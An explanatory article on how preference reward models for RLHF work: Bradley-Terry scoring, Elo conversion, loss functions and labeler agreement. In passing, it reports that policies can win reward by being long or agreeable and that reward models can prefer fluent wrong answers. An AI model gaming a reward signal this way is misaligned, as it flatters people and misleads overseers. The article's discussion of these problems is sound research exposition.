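# Preference reward models: scalar scores, Bradley-Terry log-odds and Elo, and how they are trained

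## What is a preference reward model, and how do the designs differ?

A preference reward model is a neural network that predicts which of several responses to the same prompt people would prefer. Some researchers also call it a preference model. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a numerical score instead of the next word. The higher a response's score, the more likely people should be to choose it over the others. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, and developers often use the scores to train it. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

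Reward models exist because people cannot label every output. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, receives a reward, and shifts its parameters to make well-rewarded responses more likely, repeating this a huge number of times. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they trained their own agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The gap is wider for text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got good results on a writing-style task from 5,000 human choices, each among four short continuations, while the reward model scored the two million continuations that the policy wrote during training.

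Once trained, the same model has other uses. It can pick the best of several drafts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, often had a language model write 16 responses and kept the one with the highest score, a method called rejection sampling. The reward model can also filter training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs rejection sampling over real user conversations to build a fine-tuning set for each new version of its chat characters. A third use is comparing prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted a strong GPT-3 baseline for InstructGPT, so two of them spent an hour each looking for the best text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, and they chose the text that earned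 GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

### One prompt and two responses, from label to reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow. They will cycle to the beach, he is nervous, and he would like some tips. One candidate summary, written by the poster, mentions a first date after three years in a relationship and describes him as terrified. In another, written by a policy trained only to imitate such summaries, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what he should bring.

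A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks one, say the second. The result is a comparison, a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, but not by how much.

The reward model processes the post with each summary separately. Each time, the network condenses the text into a long list of numbers at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a scalar head turns that list into a single score. The head is a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the head added 1,280 weights to 774 million parameters. The head's weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Suppose the losing summary scores 0.9 and the winner 0.3 (invented figures). Training then adjusts the head and the network beneath it to raise the winner's score relative to the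 loser's, and repeats this over the whole collection of human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such judgements. After training, they shifted all scores by a constant so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

From here on no labeler needs to be present. The policy writes a new summary *y* of a post *x*, the reward model gives it a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the policy trains on a slightly corrected version of that score:

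R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here π_RL is the policy in training, π_SFT is the imitation-trained model it started from, and β sets the strength of the correction. The second term penalizes the policy for summaries to which π_SFT gives low probability. Without it, the policy could start producing text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. After this training, the policy's summary of the beach post mentions the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves, which the imitation-trained policy had left out.

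The score predicts a human choice, and human choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models in the same project predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of new labelers with just under 70%. So a reward model that disagrees with the labelers on a quarter of the pairs may be about as accurate as such noisy labels allow.

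The answer that people are predicted to choose may also not be the better one. Bai and colleagues describe a question about how US presidential elections work, with two answers written by researchers. Their preference models strongly favored a fluent, detailed answer that gave the wrong number of electors over one that admitted ignorance and suggested Google. Bai and colleagues suspect that the human-written answers differed too much from the machine-written ones in the training data. They may be right, but they also report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, so the models may have been predicting the crowdworkers' choices quite well.

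### "Scalar" and "Bradley-Terry" are not opposites

The standard preference reward model is both a "scalar reward model" and a "Bradley-Terry reward model", though newcomers often take these terms for rival designs. It outputs one number, a scalar, for each response, and it uses the Bradley-Terry assumption that the difference between two such numbers is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. This assumption also supplies the loss for training on comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues built such a model by removing the layer GPT-3 uses to choose its next token, having the network output a scalar reward, and training it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the same combination as the canonical one.

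People usually contrast Bradley-Terry training with regression, in which a model with the same scalar head learns to reproduce grades. But the term "Bradley-Terry" is also used loosely. Nie and colleagues call both their preference models Bradley-Terry models, although one takes in two responses at once and need not give either a score of its own.

Reward model designs are easier to tell apart by two properties than by their names. The first is whether the model scores a response alone or reads it together with a competing response. The second is whether it learned from comparisons or from ratings, which grade a single response on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4.

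| | Learned from comparisons | Learned from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores each response alone** | InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model (Ouyang and colleagues) | The reward function of Böhm and colleagues (2019) for news summaries |
| **Reads both responses together** | The pairwise preference model of CharacterFlywheel (Nie and colleagues) | No established model |

Böhm and colleagues, whose work Stiennon and colleagues cite as a close predecessor, learned their reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. For Meta's system, Nie and colleagues also train models to predict what a user does after a single response, such as giving it a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Each of these outcomes is in effect a rating on a two-point scale, so this one production system covers all three occupied cells.

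The fourth cell is empty, probably because a rating applies to one response, so showing the model a second one adds little. The closest designs are listwise models, which read a set of candidates and output a ranking or a set of scores. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *IRPM* that those scores can shift when the set changes.

Most developers collect comparisons rather than ratings, mainly because comparisons suit labelers better. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Christiano and colleagues had reported similar findings for video clips. Song and colleagues add that ratings of single responses cost more to gather at scale. Some developers collect more detailed judgments but don't use all the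 detail in training. Lambert notes that developers who have ratings commonly reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected". Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

A model that scores each response separately produces one number per response, which is what reinforcement learning needs. A model that reads two responses together can check one against the other directly, but its judgment is about the pair. Song and colleagues note that turning these judgments into a score for each of *n* candidates often requires comparing every pair. For 16 candidates, that means 120 readings, compared with 16 for a model that scores them one by one.

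### From Atari to chat assistants

The method began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players by having contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long. They already used the Bradley-Terry model to fit the reward. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 with mixed success. The policy learned a cheerful or descriptive style from very few labels, but on summarization it copied whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues did much better in 2020 with larger models and closer contact with their labelers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that learning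 from preferences improved greatly on plain imitation for tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as summarization, but hardly at all where an answer is simply right or wrong. They also tried a preliminary round of training on forum votes. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the range of requests customers typed into OpenAI's Playground, and labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same year, Bai and colleagues trained one assistant for both helpfulness and harmlessness, updating its reward model and policy roughly every week with new human choices.

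Papers from 2026 disagree about which kind of reward model is now standard. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says that scalar models fitted to pairwise preferences "remain the standard reward interface in RLHF pipelines". *CDRRM* (2026) says the field has already shifted to generative reward models, which are language models that write out a critique or a chain of reasoning before they reach a verdict. *Open Rubric System* faults scalar models for reducing varied preferences to one number and offers its own method as a complement to them, so its admission that they are still standard probably deserves some weight. Meta's practice also fits that account. Nie and colleagues built two preference models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one that scores each response on its own and one that reads responses in pairs. The first supplies the main reward in reinforcement learning, and both help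 decide which version of the chat model to release.

One argument for generative models is transparency, since a bare score gives no reasons. *RubricBench* (2026) links this opacity to policies that win reward simply by being long or agreeable. It also acknowledges that a written critique can rationalize a biased verdict. Lambert's textbook reports that generative models are less accurate than ordinary reward models in tests, but newer figures collected by Song and colleagues no longer support this. On RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model favors the response marked as better, the best scalar and the best generative model in their table tie at 93.8%. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and stylistic bias, the same scalar model scores 67.3% and the best generative one scores 90.3%.

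Those two differ in base model and training data as well as design, though. The fairest comparison in the table is between two 27-billion-parameter models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each trained on 237,000 examples. The generative model scores higher on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%), but the Bradley-Terry model scores higher on Preference Proxy Evaluations (67.5% to 62.3%), a larger test that draws partly on real users' votes.

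## How are a score, a log-odds and an Elo rating related?

Before training, the reward model in the beach example scored the losing summary 0.9 and the winning one 0.3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores, 0.6, as the predicted log-odds that the higher-scored summary is preferred. A difference in Elo ratings expresses the same prediction in a different unit, just as a temperature difference of 10 degrees Celsius is also one of 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

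### From strengths to log-odds

The model is older than its name. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Zermelo gave each player a positive number, the player's strength, and assumed that the chance of winning is a player's share of the two strengths combined:

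P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

In a reward model, the players are responses, and a response wins when a human chooses it over another. A response of strength 3 should beat a response of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Here the sum in the denominator cancels, and the odds that A beats B are simply s_A / s_B, or 3 to 1 in the example. Taking the natural logarithm turns this ratio into a difference:

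log-odds = ln s_A − ln s_B

Now call r = ln s the score. Solving for the probability gives the usual form of the model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, working with r also means the number no longer has to be positive. That suits a scalar head, which can output any number.

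In the beach example, the model initially scores the wrong summary 0.6 higher than the right one, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that people would choose the wrong one. If the right summary scores 1.5 after training and the wrong one scores 0.3, the right summary is ahead by 1.2. Since e^1.2 is 3.32, the odds in its favor are 3.32 to 1, and the predicted probability that people would choose it is 3.32 / 4.32, or 77%.

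One justification for the Bradley-Terry model is that odds should multiply along a chain. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this argument to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. If people prefer A to B at 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, then they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. The log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C therefore equal those of A over C. So we can pick any item C as a reference and use each item's log-odds against C as its score. The log-odds between any two items are then the difference of their scores, which gives the Bradley-Terry model without first assuming that items have strengths.

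The multiplication rule has some intuitive support. If A and C never meet, you can compare them only through B. You count a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C if both results go the other way, and nothing otherwise. The ratio of A's chance of a win to C's is then exactly the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Hamilton and colleagues report that Thomas Jech, who made this argument in 1983, thought it showed the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim they call "a little bold". I think that criticism is too mild, since nothing forces human preferences to obey the rule. The rule does let the model get the probabilities for all 120 pairs among 16 responses from just 15 score differences.

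The main alternative to Bradley-Terry comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people perceive an item's true quality plus a random error each time they judge it. The item with the higher perceived quality wins. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which the chance of winning is the area under a normal curve up to the scaled quality gap. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is Bradley-Terry. The two models differ only in their link function, the curve that converts a score gap into a probability.

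The choice between Bradley-Terry and Thurstone rarely matters. Hamilton and colleagues say that the fitted models are usually very similar, and if you stretch Thurstone's normal curve to match the logistic one as closely as possible, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point. They do give very different odds for lopsided pairs. At a score gap of 6, Bradley-Terry gives the weaker item about 1 chance in 400, and the stretched normal curve gives it about 1 in 4,700. Simplicity is a decent reason to prefer Bradley-Terry for reward models, because only the logistic link makes a score difference equal to the log-odds. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), the Glicko chess ratings are based on Bradley-Terry and Microsoft's TrueSkill on Thurstone.

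### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess still uses. In its usual modern form, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a base of 10 in place of *e*, and with ratings divided by 400. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To convert between the two scales, set the odds equal:

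10^((R_A − R_B)/400) = e^(r_A − r_B)

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

R_A − R_B = (400 / ln 10) × (r_A − r_B) ≈ 173.7 × (r_A − r_B)

A score gap of 1.2 is about 208 Elo points. A lead of 100 Elo points means odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, and a 64% chance of winning.

| Score gap (log-odds) | Odds | Probability of winning | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 100 |
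| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 1.2 | 3.32 to 1 | 77% | 208 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 400 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% | 521 |

Bai and colleagues give the conversion factor as 174 and call win fractions, Elo scores and preference-model scores conceptually "interchangeable". They still report crowdworkers' preferences in Elo and preference models' outputs as raw scores, so that readers don't confuse the two.

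Bai and colleagues write the win fraction as 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)), where Δ is a difference in Elo scores. Because the exponent has no minus sign, the formula is right only if Δ is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. If Δ is read as the model's own lead, a model that is 100 points ahead comes out winning 36% of the time instead of 64%. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for ranking models on scientific questions, explicitly writes the exponent with the opponent's rating minus the model's own. Bai and colleagues use the opposite convention when they check their preference models' predictions with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the higher score minus the lower.

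The conversion between score differences, win rates and Elo points is exact for one pair of responses, but it doesn't hold when whole policies are compared by scores averaged over prompts, because σ is nonlinear. Suppose policy A's responses score 3 higher than policy B's on half of the prompts and 1 lower on the other half. The average lead is 1, which converts to a 73% win rate and 174 Elo points. But A wins 95% of the comparisons on the first half and 27% on the second, for an overall rate of 61%, or about 78 Elo points. So an average reward gain multiplied by 174 may be far from the Elo gain measured from human votes, even if every score is right.

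### Three things called Elo

"Elo" can mean the scale above, a rule for updating ratings after each game, or a set of ratings fitted to all games at once. People often confuse these, and much of their criticism of "Elo" applies only to the update rule.

The rule itself is short. Before a game, the formula gives each player an expected result E, which is the probability of winning. The actual result S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Afterwards,

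new R = old R + K × (S − E)

where K is a constant that sets how far ratings move. Two players who both start at 1000 each expect 0.5. With K = 32, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. An upset moves the ratings a lot, and a predictable win hardly moves them.

The final Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B play twenty games at K = 32, and A wins the first ten and loses the last ten. Their record is even, but A ends up about 130 points behind, which implies that B will win 68% of future games. If the ten losses come first, A ends up 130 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight is often useful in chess, where players improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing language models is a static problem and that the order of the votes adds error that isn't in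 the data. A common remedy is to shuffle the games many times and average the ratings, which reduces the error, although the update rule itself still depends on order.

Maximum likelihood removes the dependence on game order because it finds the ratings that make the whole record of results most probable. For the twenty games above, it gives A and B equal ratings. With more players, the best-fitting ratings make each player's expected wins, summed over the games played, equal their actual wins. Zermelo's algorithm is still the classical way to find these ratings, though *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that it can be slow and that a newer variant usually converges much faster.

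The fit gives every player a finite rating only if, however you split the players into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. For example, a player who has won every game would get an infinite rating, because every increase in the rating makes that record more probable.

Elo's update rule is closely related to the full maximum-likelihood fit. Liu and colleagues show that each update is a small step that increases the likelihood of a single game's result. On the log-odds scale, K = 32 moves a score by at most 0.18 per game. They criticize the method because these single-game steps rarely settle down. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* note that the steps do converge on the maximum-likelihood ratings if K shrinks at a suitable rate. The problem is therefore the fixed K, which chess organizers have good reason to use but people ranking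 language models mostly don't.

Elo and Bradley-Terry share the same underlying model of preference, because Elo's formula for the chance of winning is the Bradley-Terry formula. When writing about model rankings treats them as competitors, it is comparing ways to estimate the ratings. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, adopted Bradley-Terry over Elo because it is more stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends Bradley-Terry whenever the full history of games is available.

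Askell and colleagues ranked their own language models with the full fit rather than game-by-game updates. They collected about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons from contractors, counted how often each model beat each of the others, and found one Elo score per model by minimizing the same loss they used to train preference models.

They also describe their preference models as learning an "Elo-like score", using "Elo" even more loosely. The score resembles an Elo rating in that each item gets one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which item wins. But a preference model of this kind has no opponents, K-factor or history of games, and its scores aren't in chess points.

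Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) do something similar in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the paper on DeepMind's chat agent Sparrow. They call their preference reward models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models". Sparrow's raters often chose the best of three or four responses, so the formula has to cover more than two. The chance that people pick a given response is its strength divided by the strengths of all the candidates added together:

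P(i is chosen) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

This is the softmax function, which reduces to σ of the score difference when there are two candidates. For scores of 1.5, 0.3 and 0, the probabilities are 66%, 20% and 15% after rounding. The first response is 3.32 times as likely to be chosen as the second, the same ratio as without the third. Because the formula uses *e* instead of 10, one unit of Sparrow's "Elo" score corresponds to 174 chess Elo points.

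### Rating a list and learning a function

Chess ratings and Askell and colleagues' ranking of their models both rate the items on a fixed list. Each item has its own number, the data are games between items on the list, and a new item has no meaningful rating until it has played. This works well when each item plays many games.

Responses from a language model are almost never compared many times. The policy may write a given summary once, and a labeler may compare it with one other summary and never see it again. If we fitted a separate strength for each response, a single comparison would push the winner's score toward infinity and the loser's toward minus infinity, and we could not use the fit to score a new response. Even a fixed set of items needs repeated comparisons. For marking school essays, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe,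 Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 data sets which suggests that about ten comparisons per essay are generally enough for a reliable scale. The paper also warns that strengths become unstable when the comparisons are sparse or poorly connected.

A reward model gets around this by replacing the list of strengths with a function. The network computes each score r(x, y) from the text, and the Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was:

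P(y_1 preferred to y_2, given x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

All responses now share the network's parameters. If labelers keep choosing summaries that mention the first date over ones that leave it out, training changes the parameters in a way that affects the score of every summary with a similar feature, including summaries nobody has written yet. Fang and colleagues describe this as the step from rating objects to learning a reward function, which can predict preferences for unseen pairs of prompt and response.

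A chess player's rating is based on that player's own games, whereas a new response's score depends entirely on what the network has learned from other responses, which may be wrong. For a well-connected fixed list, the likelihood has a single peak once you set one item's score to zero, so any competent method finds the same ratings. A neural network's parameters have no such guarantee, and two training runs on the same comparisons can produce different functions that fit the data about equally well.

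### The free constant

Add 100 to every rating in a chess federation and no prediction changes, since every difference stays the same. The same is true of a reward model, with one twist. Its free constant can be different for every prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the scores of all responses to that prompt:

σ([r(x, y_1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_2) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

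Adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so the probability stays the same. The two beach summaries could score 1.5 and 0.3, or 101.5 and 100.3, and people would still choose the first with a probability of 0.77. The constant can differ between posts, so the scores of another post's summaries could stay the same or all drop by 50.

This happens because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. The prompts are like chess leagues whose players never meet. Results within each league show how much stronger one player is than another, but not whether the average player in one league is better than the average player in another. So if a summary of the beach post scores 1.5 and a summary of a different post scores 0.8, the comparisons alone give no reason to think the first summary is better. The network still assigns some level to each prompt, but that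 level comes from its starting point and the details of training.

The comparisons do, however, determine how far apart the scores of two responses to one prompt should be. Doubling all scores turns a gap of 1.2 into 2.4, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 77% to 92%.

For a fixed list, statisticians usually settle the constant by making the scores add up to zero or by setting one item's score to zero. Developers of reward models do similar things. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the average human-written summary scored zero, which moves all prompts by the same amount and preserves the differences in level between them. Glaese and colleagues added a penalty during training, the square of the summed scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores for every prompt toward an average of zero. Zero then means roughly "as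 good as the usual candidates for this prompt", so a response that scores zero can still be terrible if the usual candidates are.

Sparrow's raters could partly correct for that by marking all the responses in a comparison as bad. In those cases, Glaese and colleagues trained the model as if the rater had chosen an extra "phantom" candidate with a fixed score of 0. Because the phantom's score is fixed, a constant added to the real responses' scores no longer cancels. If two real responses both score 0, the phantom has a 33% chance of being chosen, and if both score −2, it has a 79% chance. Training on these ratings therefore pushes the scores of bad responses below zero even when all of them are equally bad, which ordinary comparisons between them could not do.

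## How is a reward model fitted to comparisons?

In the beach example, training raised the winning summary's score from 0.3 to 1.5 and lowered the losing one's from 0.9 to 0.3. It did this by minimizing a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the labeler's choice a higher probability. For each small batch of comparisons, the training program computes the loss, works out how each parameter of the network affects it, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces it.

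### From text to score

To start training, developers replace the word-prediction layer of an existing language model with a scalar head. They choose different language models for this. Ouyang and colleagues used a GPT-3 model that they had already fine-tuned on answers written by labelers. OpenAI did much the same for the web-searching question answerer in *WebGPT* (2021). Meta built its reward model directly on the pretrained checkpoint, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

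The network scores the two responses in separate passes with the same parameters, so their order doesn't matter. The head converts a hidden state, which is a list of numbers the network computes at each token, into a score. It uses the hidden state at the last token because this kind of language model processes text from left to right. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole response. Software usually pads the shorter texts in a batch with meaningless tokens to make them equally long, so the code has to find the last real token. The example code in Lambert's textbook counts the real tokens in each text and takes the hidden state at the final one.

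Askell and colleagues got better results by adding a special end-of-context token to every text and reading the score there. They reused the token that normally marks the start of a text. They offer two explanations for the improvement. The first is that a word or two can change or reverse the meaning of a passage. "He is nervous about his date" is a fair summary of the beach post, but "He is nervous about his date next month" is wrong, since the date is tomorrow. The second is that without a marker, the input doesn't show where a text ends, so the network has to have a score ready at every token that could plausibly be the last, instead of only at the marker.

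They compared models with and without the preliminary training on forum votes, and the token helped in both cases, though elsewhere in the paper they say only that it "sometimes improves performance". They did not test the two explanations separately. Lambert describes scoring the hidden state at an end-of-sequence token as the usual practice now.

### The loss and its gradient

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, the method that also fits ratings to a full record of games. If the labelers' choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones, each of which is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

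L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If Δ is the gap r_chosen − r_rejected, the same loss is log(1 + e^−Δ), the form Askell and colleagues use. The logarithms are natural, and the training program averages the loss over the batch.

Lambert points out that maximizing the average log-probability is not the same as maximizing the average probability. The difference is largest for the model's worst mistakes. When Δ is −5, the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of less than 1%. Increasing Δ raises that probability at a rate of only 0.007 per unit, but raises the log-probability at a rate of 0.993. A model trained on plain probabilities would therefore hardly learn from such a pair. That would help if the label were wrong, but it would be a serious handicap early in training, when most mistakes are the model's rather than the labeler's.

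To see what training does to the scores, differentiate the loss with respect to the gap:

dL/dΔ = −e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) = −σ(−Δ)

The chosen response's score enters the gap with a plus sign and the rejected one's with a minus sign. The gradient for the network's parameters is therefore

∇L = −σ(−Δ) × [∇r(x, y_chosen) − ∇r(x, y_rejected)]

The expression in brackets is the direction to move the parameters to widen the gap. The factor in front, σ(−Δ), scales the pair's contribution to the update. It is the probability the model gave to the labeler making the opposite choice, so pairs where the model already confidently predicts the labeler's choice have little influence.

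The trained scores of 1.5 and 0.3 differ by 1.2, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.77. The loss is the negative log of that probability, 0.263, and the gradient weight is 0.23. If a second labeler sees the same two summaries and picks the other one, the gap is −1.2, the loss is 1.463, and the weight is 0.77. The second label's gradient points in the opposite direction and is more than three times as large.

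| Gap between chosen and rejected | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1.2 | 23% | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These opposing pushes make the gap settle at the log-odds. Suppose 77 of 100 labelers choose the first summary and 23 choose the second. At a gap of 1.2, each of the 77 comparisons pushes to widen the gap with a weight of 0.23, and each of the other 23 pushes to narrow it with a weight of 0.77. Both totals are about 17.7, so the gap stays at 1.2. If the gap were smaller, the majority's total push would be stronger and widen it, and if it were larger, the minority's would be stronger and narrow it.

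Most pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, without ever reaching zero. A network that has memorized a pair can therefore always lower its loss by widening the gap. The network learns moderate gaps only because it has to fit many similar pairs at once, some of which labelers decided one way and some the other. This is a good reason not to train it on the same pairs repeatedly, since repetition makes memorization more likely.

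### Rankings of several responses

Collecting several judgments about each prompt saves time, because the labeler only has to read the prompt once. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to each prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. About 33,000 training prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

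At first they shuffled all these pairs into one large dataset as unrelated examples, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass meant eight separate updates on the same text. The 36 pairs from such a ranking also contain less information than 36 independent judgments would, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

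Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and treat them as a single item in a batch. The loss for the item is the average over its pairs:

L = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse)

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking. Suppose labelers rank four responses A, B, C and D in that order, and all four scores are still zero. Each pair then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a weight of 0.5. A wins three pairs, for a net push of 1.5. B wins two and loses one, for a net push of 0.5. C's net push is −0.5 and D's is −1.5. Dividing by six, the number of pairs, gives 0.25, 0.08, −0.08 and −0.25. The network makes one update that reflects the whole order, whereas shuffling the pairs would push B's score up in two updates and down in a third, at unrelated points in training.

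Grouping also saves computation. The network processes each of nine responses once and reuses the nine scores in all 36 pairs, whereas processing each pair separately would take 72 passes. Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping also gave much better validation accuracy and loss. As Lambert points out, the averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from counting more. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

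For Llama 3, Meta's annotators sometimes edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. In training, Meta put each prompt and all its responses in a single row of text, with the responses in random order, so the network processed the prompt only once. Meta calls this an approximation to scoring the responses in separate rows, presumably because earlier responses in the row can affect the scores of later ones. In Meta's tests, the single-row method made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

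The pairwise loss is not the only way to use a ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices: the labeler picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each choice follows the softmax formula that Sparrow used for picking one response out of several. If r_1 is the score of the top-ranked response, r_2 the score of the second, and so on down to r_K, then

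P(ranking) = Π_k [ e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + … + e^(r_K)) ]

and the loss is −log P(ranking). With two responses this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. Take three responses with scores of 1.5, 0.3 and 0, ranked in that order. The first has a 65.6% chance of coming top, the second then has a 57.4% chance against the third, and the whole ranking has a probability of 37.7% and a loss of 0.98.

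Multiplying the probabilities of the three separate pairs gives 36.1% instead. This figure differs because the pairwise calculation treats the three results as independent, which gives about 16% probability to circular outcomes, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A labeler who sorts responses into an order cannot produce these outcomes, so Plackett-Luce describes the ranking task more accurately. The practical difference may be small, because under Plackett-Luce each pair taken alone still follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same scores, and with enough data both losses lead to the same scores. Lambert mentions that Plackett-Luce was used for the early open chat models Starling 7B and 34B.

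### Ties, noise and bad options

A labeler who finds two responses equally good has told the developer something useful, namely that their scores should be close. The basic loss has no place for this. OpenAI's solution in *WebGPT* was to treat a tie as a label of 50% for each side. The general form, for a label that gives the first response a target probability p, is

L = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

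where Δ is now the first response's score minus the second's. Its derivative with respect to Δ is simply σ(Δ) − p, the predicted probability minus the target. For a tie at a gap of 1.2, the derivative is 0.27, so training narrows the gap, and it stops doing so when the scores are equal. Sparrow's developers extended the same idea to longer lists and gave every tied response an equal target.

Other developers discard such cases. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences, and Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model. This removes many nearly random labels, but also the most direct evidence that some pairs of responses should have nearly equal scores. The model then has to learn this from labelers' disagreements on other pairs.

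Those disagreements are common. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3%. Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed on about 73%. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three responses 67% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The same rate of agreement between labelers can imply different limits on a reward model's accuracy. If labelers are interchangeable and every pair is equally difficult, 72.6% agreement means that each labeler picks the more popular response 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model could predict 84% of labels. But the same agreement rate would also arise if 45% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and labelers chose at random on the rest, and then no model could do better than 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues'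 reward models reached 72.4%, so they were somewhere between 0.2 and 11 points below the best possible accuracy. Narrowing that range would require repeated labels on the same pairs.

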